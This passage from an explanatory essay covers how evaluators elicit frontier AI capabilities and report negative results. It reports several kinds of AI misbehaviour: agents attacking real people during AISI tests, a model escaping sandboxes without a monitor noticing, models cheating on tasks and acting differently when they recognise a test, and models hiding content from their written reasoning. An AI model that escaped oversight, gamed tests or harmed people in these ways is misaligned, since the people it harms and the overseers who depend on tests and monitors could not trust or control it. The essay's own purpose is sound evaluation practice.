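The forecasts also assume that the pattern among the ten highest values continues beyond them. This assumption is reasonable if success depends on many small differences in wording. It fails for a password, which can work every time while every other query almost never works. The researchers tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, so a forecast for billions of conversations assumes the pattern holds well beyond that range.

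### How evaluators try to get a model's best

Evaluators can make a failure more informative by giving the model the advantages an attacker would have. AISI gave its agents internet access in cybersecurity tests for this reason. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its highest-risk tests after some agents used this access against real people. It tightened control of internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. These precautions may weaken elicitation, because an agent without internet access can fail at a task that a criminal's agent would solve by looking something up.

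The software around a model also affects its results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research with more than 30 frontier systems. The trade association techUK, in its summary of the report, lists scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out multi-step tasks) as a key factor in improving performance. A model that fails in a plain chat window may therefore succeed with a search tool and a way to run code.

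Testers usually switch off a developer's safeguards as well, which Anthropic describes as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. In September 2026 it released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with more permissive safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both bases its risk assessments on tests of Mythos. Those tests measure what the model can do, and Fable users may get much less.

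A model can refuse a task even without these safeguards. For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. A monitor had access only to the models' actions. The tested version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards off but still refused in 64% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

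If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. This figure is a better guide to how often it escaped in practice, but the 45% is a better guide to its ability. OpenAI separates claims about what a model can be made to do from claims about how well safeguards work. A refusal is a good result for a safeguard, but it is almost no evidence about the model's ability.

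Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Successful tests can establish the first claim directly, but the second rests on failed tests and so depends on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic says it holds this second judgement "with some uncertainty". After its own tests, the outside research organisation METR agreed with Anthropic that the danger from a different risk, the automation of AI research, was low.

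Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Presenting a negative finding as a probability is sensible, because evaluators can revise it when a new elicitation method appears.

### Controls that evaluators have lost

Evaluators who use a developer's hosted models can no longer try every sampling setting. Since Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026, Anthropic has rejected requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* confirms the restriction for customers of Amazon's cloud service. Users cannot set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra either. Anthropic and AWS both say that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical answers.

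The same request can have a different result through a reseller. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, accepts a temperature setting for Opus 4.7 and silently ignores it. Someone who compared five temperatures this way would sample from the same distribution five times and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model.

Anthropic has also stopped customers from writing the start of a model's answer, so outside evaluators can't use the fixed openings that greatly improved some base models' performance in mathematics. They can still change the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the effort level, which controls how much the model thinks and writes.

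Anthropic offers five effort levels, from low to max, and recommends testing max where capability matters more than cost. It warns that the extra thinking may bring diminishing returns and that the model can overthink simple tasks. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, published by Anthropic, lists the default as high for Claude Opus 5 but medium for Opus 5.5. An evaluator who tested both models at their defaults could therefore underestimate how much the newer one had improved. Setting both to the same level would not make the tests identical either, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more at a given level.

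Being unable to set the temperature may matter little to an evaluator worried about misuse of a hosted model, because other customers can't set it either. But anyone who stole the weights could choose any temperature and any opening text. To assess that risk, an outside evaluator needs the developer to provide the same controls.

### When the prompt reveals the test

A prompt also gives the model evidence about its situation. In the Bayesian account, a prompt that describes a simulated network with a hidden file very likely comes from a test. An evaluator who rewrites a prompt to bring out a skill may therefore also change how the model responds to being tested.

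Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic judged that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these numbers and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, including in which direction.

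The gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use can go in either direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models behaved worse when researchers removed their awareness of being tested and better when researchers added it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use, and reports that all six models studied did worse in the tests.

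Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. The largest gaps between tests and real use occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, so a model may do badly on a test because it has misunderstood what the test is for.

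A smaller experiment seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without this line in the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The line mentions behaviour, so it reveals part of the test's purpose, which may explain why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement did not. The two experiments also used different models, and peralice calls the result tentative.

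Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to find out whether it suspects it is being tested, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

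In one of AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved contest problems without writing out any working. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that any earlier model solved would take about 6. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results do not show how often models hide their suspicions unprompted. Even so, reasoning that does not mention a test is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise one.

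*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators not to dismiss a model's bad behaviour because the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In replications of the test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

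An evaluator can give the model several versions of the same task that differ only in how much they resemble a test. If the results differ, no single score describes the model. Matching results offer some reassurance, but the model may have recognised every version as a test.

### What a negative result should state

Readers can interpret a failure to find a capability only if they know what the evaluators tried.

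| Information to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, safeguards and any helpful-only version | Refusals can hide an ability |
| Number of prompts, who wrote them and how | The result may not extend to other kinds of prompt |
| Samples per prompt | They determine the bound for each prompt |
| Temperature, truncation, effort level and length limit | A low setting or an early cut-off can cause failures |
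| Tools, and time spent improving the set-up | An attacker may have better tools and more time |
| Any fine-tuning, with the number and source of examples | Training can recover abilities that prompts miss |
| Definition of success, and the checker's error rate | A missed success looks like a failure |
| Refusals and unfinished answers, counted separately | Neither is evidence of inability |
| Results on a capability the model is known to have | They show whether the method can find anything |
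| Signs that the model recognised the test | It may behave differently elsewhere |

With this information, an evaluator can make a precise claim. Suppose the evaluator draws 400 prompts at random from those written by a group of security students, samples 25 responses to each, and finds no working attack. The average success rate over all the students' prompts is then below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. Any one of the 400 prompts could still work 11% of the time. Because the claim specifies who wrote the prompts, a reader can see that it doesn't cover prompts by professional hackers.

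### Whether finite effort can bound a capability

A critic may object that even a perfect report of a failed search for a capability establishes very little. There are too many prompts to try them all, a single prompt can reveal a hidden capability, and someone may soon invent a better elicitation method. On this view, no finite amount of testing can establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

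The objection is right about claims that a model cannot do something under any prompt. But most decisions about releasing a model depend on whether a particular group of people could elicit the capability with the time, money and access they are likely to have. If the evaluators had more of all three and more skill, their failure is good evidence that those people would fail too. This comparison is hard to make because a few dozen evaluators may work for weeks, while millions of users can try prompts for years and share the ones that work.

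Inconclusive evidence can also be useful. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to have some capability, and uses a method that finds such capabilities 90% of the time when they are present. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 50% to 9%. If the method works only 20% of the time, it falls only to 44%. Evaluators can estimate these detection rates through experiments on locked models, although a method may do worse on capabilities that nobody hid on purpose.

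Fine-tuning answers part of the objection, because it doesn't require anyone to find the right prompt. But it did not unlock every locked model, and a large training set can teach a model something new. Automated prompt search has similar problems. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can miss a behaviour that is there, or find one too rare to ever come up in practice.

Testing can also continue after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using it to forecast how much longer a company can run the model at low risk. If the forecast worsens, a company that hosts its model can add safeguards or withdraw it. But a company can't take back weights it has published, so its negative result has to hold for every prompt, sampling method and training technique that people develop later.
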